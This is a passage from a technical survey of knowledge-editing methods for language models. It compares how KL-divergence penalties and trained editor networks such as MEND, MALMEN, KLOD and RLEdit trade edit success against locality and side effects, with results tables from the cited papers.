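The edit loss can also be computed at different token positions. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (Xiong, Tan and Chen, 2025) distinguishes editors that compute it only at the final prediction token from those that use every token of the edit target. The fine-tuning method that did so well in Yang, Tang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct used every token. A single-token version made none of the same 1,000 edits successfully, even with the improved training schedule.

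### The cost of running the original model

Computing the penalty requires the original model's distributions as well as the edited model's. The usual way to get the original model's distributions is to run a frozen copy of it during training. They can also be saved in advance, but this takes a lot of space. With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary and two bytes per probability, each position takes 200 kilobytes, so the 9,600 answers that each model generated in Shi and colleagues' study would need roughly 650 gigabytes.

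The copy takes less memory and computation if the edit changes only one matrix, because the two models then share all their other weights and compute the same thing up to the edited layer. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) presents a fine-tuning method with two KL terms that edits a single matrix in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It reports 0.37 seconds per CounterFact edit, compared with 0.16 for the same kind of fine-tuning without the KL terms. On zsRE, the times were 0.55 and 0.23 seconds.

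A KL penalty increases running time by a smaller proportion in methods that do a lot of other computation. *MetaKE* (2026) describes an editor whose KL penalty uses one short prompt about the subject of the edit. Across 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, removing the penalty reduced running time by 11.32% and lowered the score on neighboring facts by 0.79 points.

### Early results with the penalty

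In 2021, Mitchell and colleagues used fine-tuning with a KL penalty as a baseline for MEND. For each edit, they fine-tuned the last few layers until the edit target became the most likely answer or they reached 100 steps, drawing one new locality input at each step. They called this baseline an "oracle" because it had access to the training set during editing, which MEND did not need.

The table shows their results on text generation. Each edit gave the model a Wikipedia passage and a new ten-token continuation to adopt. Edit success is the average accuracy on the original passage and shortened versions of it, so it combines reliability and generality. Drawdown measures side effects as the loss of performance on other data, which here is a rise in perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better.

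| Model | Edit success without KL | Edit success with KL | Perplexity rise without KL | Perplexity rise with KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| distilGPT-2 (82 million weights) | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.938 | 0.059 |
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.195 | 0.026 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.125 | 0.109 |

On the two smaller models, the penalty removed around 90% of the perplexity rise but also reduced edit success substantially. The tradeoff was poor on GPT-J, where edit success fell by more than half and the perplexity rise shrank by only 13%. The 100-step cap may explain some of the lost success, because the penalty opposes the edit and slows it down.

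On question answering and fact-checking, the penalty lowered edit success from 0.96 to 0.89 on BART and from 0.76 to 0.64 on BERT, with no clear benefit, since accuracy drawdown was below 0.001 with or without it. However, drawdown can understate how many answers an edit changes, because right answers that become wrong can be offset by wrong answers that become right.

These results suggested that the KL penalty was a poor substitute for a trained editor, but they come from one way of fine-tuning, with a single edit, a few steps and a coefficient that Mitchell and colleagues set once for most models.

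### LocFT-BF: better fine-tuning without a penalty

Yang, Tang and colleagues' method, LocFT-BF, combines their improved training schedule with training only one part of the model. "Loc" stands for localized, and "BF" for breadth-first, their name for cycling through all the edits. When edits arrive one at a time, they suggest adding each to the accumulated set and fine-tuning again.

To decide which part to train, they separately fine-tuned five components in each of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 32 layers, for a total of 160 locations. Almost every location could hold 1,000 zsRE edits with near-perfect reliability, so they chose by side effects. Early layers gave the best generality, while later layers did the least harm to general abilities. They settled on the down-projection matrix of layer 22, the last matrix in that layer's feed-forward block.

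After 3,000 zsRE edits, LocFT-BF had a reliability of 98.97% and a generality of 75.83%. The model's average score on five general tests fell from 57.26 to 57.04. On the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, 99.80% of 100,000 edits held, and the average score fell only from 64.84 to 62.54.

LocFT-BF's loss is the cross-entropy on the edit target, −log p, with no locality penalty. Yang, Tang and colleagues did not report locality. Jeong and colleagues measured it at 1.87% after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which means the edited model kept almost none of the original model's top predictions on CounterFact's locality prompts.

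### Why cross-entropy reshuffles the other answers

KLOD keeps LocFT-BF's schedule and edits the same matrix, but uses a different loss. Jeong and colleagues start from the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to each token's raw score. For the edit target, this gradient is p − 1, where p is the target's current probability. For every other token, it is that token's own probability. Each step therefore raises the target's score and lowers the scores of the other tokens, with the most likely ones falling most.

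Suppose there are four tokens, where the edit target has an original probability of 0.05 and the others have 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10. A step of size one on the raw scores raises the target's score by 0.95 and lowers the others' by 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10. The most likely alternative was six times as probable as the least likely one before the step, but is only about 3.6 times as probable after it. The edit didn't require that change, and nothing in the loss penalizes it.

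Now suppose that training has raised the target to 0.85. The remaining 0.15 could be distributed in many ways, and cross-entropy is the same for all of them:

| Token | Original | Edited, proportions kept | Edited, reshuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit target | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.095 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.039 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.016 | 0.10 |
| Full KL | | 1.61 | 2.77 |
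| Non-target KL | | 0 | 1.22 |

The non-target KL leaves out the edit target and rescales the other probabilities to sum to one before comparing the original and edited distributions. In the reshuffled case, the original probabilities become 0.632, 0.263 and 0.105, and the edited ones become 0.067, 0.267 and 0.667. The divergence between them is about 1.22 nats.

The full KL equals the divergence from the target's rise alone, plus the non-target KL times the other tokens' total original probability. In the reshuffled case that is 1.61 + 0.95 × 1.22 = 2.77. Any edit that raises the target to 0.85 incurs the 1.61. A full KL penalty at this position therefore penalizes the edit itself as well as the reshuffling, while a non-target KL penalty penalizes only the reshuffling.

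### The three parts of KLOD's loss

KLOD minimizes

L_odds + 0.6 · L_nt + 1.2 · L_prefix

L_odds makes the edit and then stops. It uses the log odds of the target, ln(p/(1 − p)), and is zero once p reaches a threshold α, which Jeong and colleagues set to 0.85:

L_odds = max( 0, ln(α/(1 − α)) − ln(p/(1 − p)) )

With p = 0.05, the loss is 1.73 + 2.94 = 4.68. At p = 0.85, the loss is zero, whereas cross-entropy would keep pushing p toward one. For an answer of several tokens, KLOD applies the threshold to each token separately and averages the losses.

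The capped loss does not reduce reshuffling on its own. Below the threshold, its gradient has the same direction as cross-entropy's and differs only in size. The cross-entropy gradient on the target's score shrinks as 1 − p, while the capped loss's gradient stays at full strength until the threshold is reached.

L_nt is the non-target KL at each token of the answer, with the original model as the first argument. L_prefix is the full KL at the earlier positions, where the model predicts the next token of the prompt. For example, after "prime" in "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", the original model presumably expects "minister". The edit should not need to change that prediction, so KLOD compares the whole distribution at these positions.

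Both KL terms use only the text of the edit. KLOD samples no unrelated inputs during training, so it has no locality inputs. Any protection for other prompts has to come through the weights they share with the edit prompts.

### Results after 3,000 edits

Jeong and colleagues compared the methods on 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the table, locality is the percentage of answer tokens on the locality prompts for which the edited model's top choice matches the original model's. General ability is the average score on five tests.

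| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality | General ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.87 | 1.18 | 100 | 62.11 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.33 | 59.40 | 15.80 | 25.46 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.77 | 55.83 | 1.87 | 41.92 |
| KLOD, α = 0.85 | 99.70 | 47.37 | 44.75 | 60.77 |

KLOD raised locality from 1.87% to 44.75% but lowered generality by about eight points. The locality gain was similar with different random seeds. LocFT-BF's general-ability score looks oddly low here, because Yang, Tang and colleagues reported almost no loss after 3,000 CounterFact edits to the same model. The baseline may have run under worse conditions than in their own test. On zsRE, where both papers found that LocFT-BF preserved general ability, KLOD still raised locality from 51.24% to 86.47%.

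KLOD did not improve locality simply by making weaker edits. With the threshold raised to almost one, its generality was 62.35%, above LocFT-BF's, and its locality was still 19.48%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, KLOD's standard setting beat LocFT-BF on both generality (68.10% against 55.20%) and locality (29.45% against 8.13%). KLOD also kept its locality advantage in zsRE runs of up to 150,000 edits.

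The original damage was severe. At the answer tokens of the locality prompts, KL(original ‖ edited) averaged 10.1 nats after LocFT-BF and 1.1 after KLOD. On geometric average, tokens drawn from the original model therefore became about 25,000 times less probable after LocFT-BF and about three times less probable after KLOD. The change under KLOD was still large, and more than half of the top predictions differed from the original model's.

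Most of the damage came from predictions switching to tokens outside the edit target. When Jeong and colleagues trained with the capped loss alone, 98% of the predictions on the locality prompts changed, but switches to a token from the edit target accounted for only 19 percentage points of that. On zsRE, they accounted for about 0.1 of 49 percentage points.

### Which parts of KLOD matter

Jeong and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the loss. Reliability stayed above 99% in every version.

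| Version | Generality | Locality | General ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full KLOD | 47.37 | 44.75 | 60.77 |
| No KL on the prompt | 52.05 | 41.30 | 60.70 |
| No KL on the prompt, full KL on the answer | 53.72 | 32.90 | 57.72 |
| No non-target KL | 52.70 | 9.15 | 60.78 |
| Capped loss only | 61.73 | 2.02 | 44.24 |
| Cross-entropy only (LocFT-BF) | 55.83 | 1.87 | 41.92 |

The non-target KL accounts for most of the locality on CounterFact. Without it, locality falls to 9.15% but the general ability score stays at 60.78, so a model can do well on general tests even after losing most of its original predictions near the edits. On zsRE the two KL terms matter about equally, since either one alone gives a locality of 81% or 82%, compared with 51% with neither.

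Capping the target made almost no difference by itself but helped considerably when combined with a KL term. Without a KL term on the prompt, replacing cross-entropy with the capped loss raised locality from 26.77% to 41.30%. One likely reason is that cross-entropy keeps raising the target's probability after the edit has succeeded, which the KL term must counteract. Capping cross-entropy itself was less effective, giving a locality of 37.50% at about the same generality as KLOD.

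A simpler combination, cross-entropy with a full KL penalty on the answer tokens, reached a locality of 22.55%, achieving about half of KLOD's gain over LocFT-BF. Although this penalty partly opposes the edit, it gave far better locality than no penalty.

On CounterFact, the non-target KL helped most when the edit's target had been very unlikely, adding 45.7 points of locality in the quarter of edits with the lowest original probabilities, compared with 33.3 points in the quarter with the highest. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that improbable words leak more, although there was no clear difference between the quarters on zsRE.

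CounterFact's locality prompts are about subjects close to the edited ones, so preserving the order of the alternatives on 3,000 edit prompts probably helps protect the answers to them too. More distant behavior may benefit less. When Shi and colleagues taught models new facts, a KL penalty on the training answers themselves reduced the average drop in general test scores only from 28.1 to 20.6 points, while a KL penalty on general instructions reduced it to 2.4. Their penalty lacked KLOD's cap and its exclusion of the target, so the comparison is indirect. Jeong and colleagues did not compare KLOD with fine-tuning under a KL penalty on sampled unrelated inputs, combine the two, or test harmful requests.

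## Training an editor network with a KL penalty

Fine-tuning with a KL penalty requires locality inputs and the original model's outputs every time someone makes an edit. An editor network moves this cost into a training phase that comes before any edits. Developers train a separate network g, with its own weights φ, to turn an edit request e into a weight change. They choose φ to minimize the average, over many training edits, of

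edit loss of the model with weights θ₀ + g_φ(e) + λ · KL(original ‖ edited) on locality inputs

The language model's weights θ₀ stay fixed while the editor network is trained. After training, an edit takes one gradient calculation and one pass through the editor network, and it requires no locality inputs.

The drawback is that nothing measures the KL divergence when the editor makes a new edit. Fine-tuning with a penalty at least penalizes changes on some sampled inputs during each edit. With an editor network, locality depends on how similar new edits are to the training edits. The training loss is also an average, so it can be low even if a few edits do a lot of damage. A developer could compare the edited model with the original after each edit and reject bad edits, but the main editor networks don't include that step.

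Editable Neural Networks (Sinitsin et al., 2020), which Mazzia and colleagues credit with introducing the editing problem, trained the model itself so that a few ordinary gradient steps would produce a local edit. That training alters the model before anyone edits it and takes a lot of memory, so later methods trained a separate network instead.

### KnowledgeEditor: a limit that tightens during training

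De Cao and colleagues trained KnowledgeEditor with a limit on the KL divergence instead of a fixed coefficient:

minimize over φ: Σ edit loss on x̂ subject to KL(original ‖ edited) ≤ m

The sum runs over the edit input and, in some versions, its rephrasings x̂, made by translating each question into German and back. The limit m applies to inputs other than the edit. The editor takes the edit input, the model's current answer and the new answer. It doesn't take the rephrasings, because they won't be available when someone uses the editor.

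The editor produces a weight change in three steps:

1. A small recurrent network reads the edit request and condenses it into one vector.
2. For each weight matrix in the language model, five small networks turn that vector into four more vectors and a single number.
3. The four vectors combine in pairs into two matrices, a scale and an offset, and the number becomes a gate between 0 and 1.

The change to the matrix is then

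ΔW = gate · (scale ⊙ gradient + offset)

where the gradient is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for the edit and ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. A gate near zero leaves the matrix almost unchanged, so the editor can learn which matrices to edit. Building each large matrix from two vectors keeps the editor fairly small, though the one for BART still has 67 million weights, about half as many as BART itself. The gradient turned out to be essential. Without it, training on fact-checking took about ten times as long, and training on question answering never reached 75% edit success or kept half of the other answers.

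Checking the limit exactly would require computing the KL divergence on the whole data set at every training step, so De Cao and colleagues estimate it from a random sample at each step. BART can generate any text as an answer, so for that model they also sum over only the most likely answers that a search finds.

The limit m is hard to choose. If it is too small at the start, the editor may never learn to make edits. De Cao and colleagues therefore start with a loose limit and multiply it by 0.8 whenever the editor succeeds on more than 90% of validation edits. For fact-checking, the limit falls from 0.1 to 0.001, which takes 21 reductions, and for question answering it falls from 0.001 to 0.00001. Edit success takes priority because the limit tightens only when the editor passes the 90% threshold.

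The table gives the results for BART on zsRE questions. The last row applies the editor repeatedly until the edit succeeds.

| Method | Successful edits | Other answers kept | Rephrasings that also changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning all layers | 100% | 67.55% | 97.77% |
| Fine-tuning first layer | 98.68% | 91.43% | 89.86% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 94.65% | 98.73% | 86.50% |
| KnowledgeEditor, rephrasings in training | 94.12% | 98.56% | 91.20% |
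| Same, repeated until success | 99.55% | 97.68% | 93.46% |

KnowledgeEditor kept far more of the other answers than fine-tuning did. Adding rephrasings to the training loss improved generality and barely reduced locality. Generality improved more in fact-checking, where the share of rephrasings whose verdicts also changed rose from 82.69% to 95.25%. Fine-tuning all layers changed about as many rephrasings but kept 86.95% of the other verdicts, compared with 98.55% for the editor. Repeating the edit until it succeeds lowers locality on zsRE by about a point, since the loop checks only whether the new answer has appeared.

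These results are for edits the editor did not see in training, so its locality does carry over to new edits. However, De Cao and colleagues re-split zsRE so that the training and test questions cover the same types of relation. For example, an editor trained to change some people's birthplaces is tested on changing other people's birthplaces. This is a fairly easy test of generalization, and MEND's zsRE experiments use the same split.

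### MEND: learning to reshape the gradient

KnowledgeEditor also failed on larger models. When Mitchell and colleagues tried it on four models with between 2.7 and 11 billion weights, edit success was never above 4%. They suspected that the editor relied too little on the gradient when turning text into weight changes, and that its scale and offset, each built from two vectors, were too simple for longer edit targets. Their own editor, MEND, takes the gradient as its main input.

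The obstacle to training an editor network is the size of the gradient. A weight matrix with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has a gradient with 100 million entries. Suppose an editor used a single linear map to turn these entries into two vectors of length 10,000, whose outer product would be the weight change. That map would need 100 million × 20,000 weights, or 2 trillion.

MEND avoids this because the gradient has a simple structure. For one token,

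∇W = δuᵀ

where u is the vector of inputs to the layer and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The weight that connects input j to output i affects the loss only through output i, and in proportion to input j, so its gradient is δᵢuⱼ. The two vectors therefore contain everything in the gradient, using 20,000 numbers instead of 100 million. A linear map from 20,000 numbers to 20,000 needs 400 million weights. MEND reduces this further by splitting the map into two thin matrices. If the inner width were 100, for example, they would have 4 million weights between them.

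For an edit with several tokens, the gradient is a sum of such products. MEND transforms each token's pair of vectors separately and adds the results, so a longer edit can produce a more complex weight change.

The editor joins u and δ into one vector z and passes it through two layers:

h = z + ReLU( s₁ ⊙ (U₁V₁z + b) + o₁ )

output = h + ReLU( s₂ ⊙ (U₂V₂h) + o₂ )

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each product UV is one of the maps made from two thin matrices. All weight matrices of the same shape share one editor, but each layer has its own scales s and offsets o. The editor's output splits into two new vectors, ũ and δ̃. The edited weights are W − α · δ̃ũᵀ, where α is a step size learned for each layer.

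Mitchell and colleagues start U₁ and U₂ at zero, which makes the output equal to the input. Before training, the editor therefore makes something close to an ordinary gradient step, and training only has to improve on it. They also rescale each entry of u and δ to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, because the raw values can differ by several orders of magnitude. For text generation with distilGPT-2, edit success was 0.86 with both choices, 0.27 with a random start and 0.02 without rescaling. On BART it was 0.94 or higher in all three cases.

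### MEND's training loop

Each training example goes through the following steps:

1. Draw an edit input and edit target, a rephrasing of the edit input, and one random locality input.
2. Run the original model on the edit input and compute the gradient of −log p for the edit target, saving u and δ for each matrix to be edited.
3. Pass these vectors through the editor and apply the resulting weight change to get the edited model.
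4. Compute the edit loss, which is −log p of the new answer on the rephrasing.
5. Compute the locality loss, which is KL(original ‖ edited) on the locality input.
6. Add 0.1 times the edit loss to the locality loss, and adjust the editor's weights to lower the sum.

The next example starts again from the original model. The edit loss uses the rephrasing, so an edit that works only on the original wording still has a high loss. The weight of 0.1 on the edit loss is equivalent to λ = 10 in the earlier notation, a lighter penalty than the λ = 100 that Mitchell and colleagues used for most of their fine-tuning baselines.

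One locality input per example gives a very noisy estimate of the KL divergence. But training can run for up to 500,000 steps, so the editor learns from many locality inputs, whereas the fine-tuning baseline used at most 100 per edit. This is probably the biggest advantage of moving the penalty into training.

### Results on models from 82 million to 11 billion weights

The table compares MEND with plain fine-tuning of the same matrices, using the same measures of success and drawdown as before (perplexity for text generation, accuracy for the other tasks).

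| Model | Task | Fine-tuning success | MEND success | Fine-tuning drawdown | MEND drawdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| distilGPT-2 (82M) | text | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.938 | 0.225 |
| BERT (110M) | fact-checking | 0.76 | >0.99 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| BART (139M) | questions | 0.96 | 0.98 | <0.001 | 0.002 |
| GPT-Neo (2.7B) | text | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.195 | 0.057 |
| T5-XL (2.8B) | questions | 0.58 | 0.88 | <0.001 | 0.001 |
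| GPT-J (6B) | text | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| T5-XXL (11B) | questions | 0.87 | 0.89 | <0.001 | <0.001 |

MEND had the higher edit success on every model, although the difference was small on BART and T5-XXL. On text generation, it also reduced the rise in perplexity by 71% to 76%. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty did less damage than MEND on distilGPT-2 and GPT-Neo, but its edit success was less than half of MEND's.

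The question-answering and fact-checking results provide little evidence about locality, because drawdown was below 0.001 even for plain fine-tuning. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the T5 models had not finished learning to answer questions, so an edit might have acted as extra training. Drawdown here also measures only lost accuracy, so it can miss changed answers. In De Cao and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning all layers changed almost a third of BART's other answers but reduced accuracy by only 4.5% of its original value. BART had answered just 22.1% of the questions correctly before editing, so most of the changes would have replaced one wrong answer with another. The evidence that MEND makes more local edits than fine-tuning therefore comes mainly from the text-generation models.

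### Merging many edits into one weight change

To make several edits at once, MEND computes a weight change for each and adds them together. Mitchell and colleagues trained and tested it this way on BART, along with their own version of Editable Neural Networks (ENN):

| Edits at once | MEND success | MEND drawdown | ENN success | ENN drawdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.002 | 0.99 | <0.001 |
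| 5 | 0.97 | 0.005 | 0.94 | 0.007 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 0.011 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 75 | 0.78 | 0.011 | 0.16 | 0.005 |
| 125 | 0.67 | 0.012 | 0.11 | 0.006 |

MEND handled batches much better than ENN, but it still failed on a third of the edits in a batch of 125. The paper's text gives MEND's success on 25 edits as 96%, but its table gives 0.89.

Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*, attribute the problem to adding the edits' weight changes together. Suppose two edits have input vectors, or keys, of length one with a dot product of 0.5. The first edit should raise one of the layer's outputs by 1 for its key, and the second should lower the same output by 1 for its key. If each weight change is the output change times the key, their sum changes the output by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the first key and by −0.5 for the second, which is half the intended change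 in each case.

Their editor, MALMEN, keeps MEND's network but merges the changes differently. It first computes the output change dⱼ that each separate weight change would cause for its own key uⱼ. It then looks for a single weight change S that comes as close as possible to causing all of them:

minimize ‖SU − D‖² + λ_S ‖S‖²

where the columns of U are the keys, the columns of D are the desired output changes, and λ_S is a learned number that keeps S small. The solution is S = DUᵀ(UUᵀ + λ_S I)⁻¹. In the example with two keys, a λ_S close to zero would give output changes close to the desired 1 and −1. The penalty on S is necessary even so, because the matrix UUᵀ has no inverse when there are fewer keys than dimensions. When Tan and colleagues removed the penalty in a test with 512 edits, training broke down on BERT and edit success was zero on GPT-2.

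MALMEN's training loss is again an edit loss on rephrasings plus a KL penalty on unrelated inputs, using one rephrasing and one unrelated input per edit. Running thousands of edits through the editor and the language model together would take too much memory, so Tan and colleagues split the calculation in two. They first run the edited model on the rephrasings and unrelated inputs in small batches, adding up the gradient for each edited matrix. They use these totals to compute the gradient for each dⱼ, then train the editor, also in small batches. This gives the same result as the full calculation, but the stored gradients for the language model don't grow with the number of edits.

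Replacing the sum with the least-squares merge improved both reliability and locality for 512 fact-checking edits to BERT. Edit success rose from 79.1% to 93.0%, and accuracy on unrelated claims rose from 72.9% to 89.5%. MALMEN also scaled to 16,384 edits on GPT-J, which took 12.25 hours including training, compared with 33.75 hours for MEMIT.

The editor's locality is hard to judge on the larger models because the score is accuracy against an answer key. After 8,192 edits to GPT-J, 99.7% of the edits and 92.8% of the rephrasings worked, and accuracy on unrelated questions was 25.1%.

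### Editing a model that has already changed

MEND and MALMEN train their editors on gradients of the original model. The first edit or batch of edits changes the weights, so the editor then receives gradients unlike those it trained on. In sequential editing, this mismatch can grow with every edit.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, tackle this by training on whole sequences of edits. Their method, RLEdit, computes the gradient for each edit from the current weights, applies the editor's weight change, and moves on to the next edit from there. At each step the loss has three parts:

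- The edit loss and the KL penalty for the current edit.
- The same two losses for the previous k edits, with less weight on older ones.
- A penalty on the squared size of the weight change.

The KL penalty, KL(p_W₀ ‖ p_Wₜ), compares the current model with the model before any edits, not the model just before the current edit. The reference therefore stays fixed, as in Yuan and colleagues' method. The editor's weights change only at the end of the sequence, based on the total loss.

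Li and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning, with the editor as the agent, the weight change as its action and the negative loss as the reward. But they can compute the gradient of the reward directly, which is usually impossible in reinforcement learning, so RLEdit is close to ordinary training on sequences. *EMSEdit* (2025), which presents a multi-step editor network, summarizes the training losses of MEND, MALMEN and RLEdit as an edit loss plus a weighted locality loss.

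The table shows results after 8,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, made in 400 batches of 20. In the third row, Li and colleagues retrained the editor for each new round of edits.

| Method | Edit success | Generality | Locality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEND | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MALMEN | 9.87% | 9.00% | 2.11% |
| MALMEN, retrained each time | 12.23% | 11.08% | 2.43% |
| AlphaEdit | 86.83% | 81.48% | 29.09% |
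| RLEdit | 89.42% | 87.32% | 44.78% |

RLEdit was the best of these on all three measures. It took 0.22 seconds per edit, including training, compared with 6.18 seconds for AlphaEdit.

The third row weakens Li and colleagues' starting explanation. If MALMEN failed mainly because its editor did not fit the changed weights, retraining should have helped far more than it did. The review of earlier edits, the fixed reference for the KL penalty and the limit on the size of each change may matter at least as much as the fit. Li and colleagues call the review one of the key factors in keeping the method effective beyond 10,000 edits.

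Whether the older editors fail also depends on the model. On fact-checking with Gemma-2-9B, MALMEN without retraining had an edit success of 94.56% and a locality of 68.65% after 8,000 edits, almost the same as RLEdit's 95.44% and 68.76%. On zsRE with Mistral-7B, RLEdit had a locality of 27.43%, lower than a fine-tuning baseline's 42.19%, though fine-tuning made fewer than half as many successful edits.

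### PropMEND: changing the consequences too

All of these editors learn to generalize from rephrasings of the new fact, so their training doesn't cover its consequences. Tan and colleagues note that MALMEN can learn that the capital of France is Paris and still fail to answer "Of what country is Paris the capital?"

Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, train the editor on such questions directly. For the fact that Keir Starmer became prime minister of the UK, one training question asks what year the prime minister of the UK was born. The editor receives only the gradient for the fact itself, and the edit loss is now

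−(1/P) · Σ log p_edited(aᵢ | qᵢ)

where q₁ to q_P are questions about consequences and a₁ to a_P are their answers. To get a low loss, the editor has to reshape the gradient so that the edited model combines the new fact with what it already knows, such as Starmer's year of birth. The locality loss is still the KL divergence on a random unrelated question, and the weight on the edit loss is still typically 0.1.

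PropMEND also computes the gradient over every token of a sentence that states the fact, while MEND computes it only over an answer, and it edits layers further down in the model than MEND does.

Liu, Durrett and Choi first tested it on RippleEdit, an existing set of questions about the consequences of edits, using Llama-3.2-1B. They separated out the questions whose answer appears word for word in the new fact, because a model can get those right by copying. On the remaining questions, accuracy rose from 9.2% before the edit to 22.4% after it. MEND scored 8.2%, and the best other editing method scored 12.7%. Putting the new fact into the prompt without editing the model also gave 22.4%.

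Accuracy on questions whose answers should have stayed the same also rose, from 27.7% to 35.4% where copying was no help. The paper counts this as better specificity. Under the definition of locality used here, it is a useful side effect, because a perfectly local edit would have left the score at 27.7%.

Many RippleEdit questions concern obscure people, so a model may fail them because it lacks the other fact it needs. Liu, Durrett and Choi therefore built a second data set in which invented people and companies have links to well-known things. One text states that Adam Jacobson was born in the US and later lived in South Korea and China. A question then asks for the currency of the country where he was born, and the matching locality question asks for the currency of the US. They trained the editor on 4,000 such texts and tested it on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, including on entities and relations that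 were not in the training texts:

| Test questions | Consequences, before edit | Consequences, fact in prompt | Consequences, PropMEND | Locality questions, before edit | Locality questions, PropMEND |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in training | 8.0% | 63.1% | 64.0% | 91.2% | 93.6% |
| New entities | 6.8% | 59.4% | 34.7% | 89.9% | 83.0% |
| New relations | 10.5% | 58.6% | 33.3% | 87.3% | 84.8% |
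| Both new | 9.1% | 51.9% | 17.7% | 91.1% | 85.8% |

On familiar entities and relations, PropMEND did about as well as putting the fact in the prompt. Most of this performance came from the training questions. In a version that edited fewer layers, replacing those questions with rephrasings cut the score from 56.7% to 10.6%.

The lower rows test whether an editor network's training carries over to new edits, which all editor networks depend on. When both the entities and the relations were new, PropMEND answered only 17.7% of the consequence questions correctly. This was better than the other editing methods, but about a third of the score with the fact in the prompt. Accuracy on the locality questions also fell by between 2.5 and 6.9 points, whereas it had risen slightly on familiar material. Training included the KL penalty in every case, so a penalty that works well on familiar edits can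 protect the model less on new kinds of edits.

More training did not solve this. The score on familiar material rose to 98.5% with 30,000 training texts and an editor of 3.4 billion weights, more than twice the size of the model it was editing. But the score when both entities and relations were new was practically unchanged at 17.8%, and accuracy on the locality questions fell slightly to 84.0%.

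Liu, Durrett and Choi tested only single edits and short answers. In a preliminary study, they found that PropMEND tended to make longer answers worse. The locality questions all have short answers, so they would not reveal this damage.

### Adding a check when the model runs

An editing method can rely less on the editor's generalization by deciding, for each prompt, whether the edit should apply. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (Liu, Song et al., 2025) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small network to replace the model's internal representation of an edited entity. A text-matching step checks each prompt for the names of edited entities. If it finds none, the original model runs as usual, so its output is exactly the same as before.

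The KL penalty is then needed only to protect other facts about the edited entities, such as a person's profession when the edit changes their birthplace. The paper puts the edited model first in the divergence, the reverse of the usual order. Liu, Song and colleagues report making 10,000 edits at once to Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B while preserving the models' general abilities.

This kind of locality depends on the matching step, which compares spellings approximately and could miss an entity or find one that isn't there. The approach also loses one advantage of an editor network like MEND, which can make a new edit without further training. The replacement network has to train on the particular facts it will insert, using sentences that another language model writes about each entity.

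## Choosing the inputs on which behavior must stay fixed

A KL penalty compares the original and edited models only on the inputs a developer supplies. Existing methods take these inputs from very different sources, and every choice leaves some of the model's behavior without direct protection.

### Where existing methods get their inputs

The simplest source of these inputs is the task that the edit belongs to. De Cao and colleagues trained KnowledgeEditor with other claims from FEVER, a fact-checking data set, for BERT, and with other questions from zsRE for BART. Mitchell and colleagues did the same when they trained MEND on those two models. For larger models, they tried to match the model's training data instead, using Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, for T5, and OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, for GPT-Neo and GPT-J.

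ROME, the editor introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applies its KL penalty to a single short prompt about the subject of the edit. If the edit changes Michael Jordan's sport, the prompt is "Michael Jordan is a", and the penalty discourages changes in the model's predictions about what kind of thing he is.

MEMIT has no KL penalty, but it still needs a sample of inputs on which to preserve behavior. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) wanted to preserve the edited layer's outputs for every association it already stored. They had no record of those associations, so they assumed that a random sample of inputs to the layer would represent them. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (Gangadhar and Stratos, 2024) points out that this sample comes from Wikipedia. A coefficient, typically 15,000, sets the weight of the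 old associations, so the update in effect balances the new edits against 15,000 average old associations.

| Protected inputs | Methods | Covered | Not covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other items from the same task | KnowledgeEditor, MEND on BERT and BART | Other answers in the same format | Any other task |
| Natural Questions | MEND on T5 | Short answers to general questions | Long answers, instructions, refusals |
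| OpenWebText | MEND on GPT-Neo and GPT-J | Continuing ordinary text | Replying to a user, refusals |
| One prompt about the subject | ROME | The general description of the subject | Other subjects and tasks |
| Wikipedia text | MEMIT, AlphaEdit, CrispEdit | Encyclopedic prose and facts | Conversation, refusals |

Sampling inputs from the edit's own task made sense for De Cao and colleagues' models. A BERT model fine-tuned for fact-checking only labels claims, so a sample of other claims covers nearly everything it does. A chat model also writes code, follows formatting instructions and refuses harmful requests, so a pool of factual questions covers only a small part of its behavior.

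The usual tests don't cover the behaviors missing from the penalty either. For example, Mitchell and colleagues measured MEND's drawdown on Natural Questions and OpenWebText, the same datasets they used for its penalty.

### Inputs close to the edit

Random sampling also tends to miss the inputs closest to the edit. MEND's training loop draws each locality input independently of the edit so that the two are unlikely to be related. If each edit had ten close neighbors in a pool of 100,000 questions, one training example in 10,000 would pair an edit with one of its neighbors. A training run of 500,000 steps would include about 50 such pairs.

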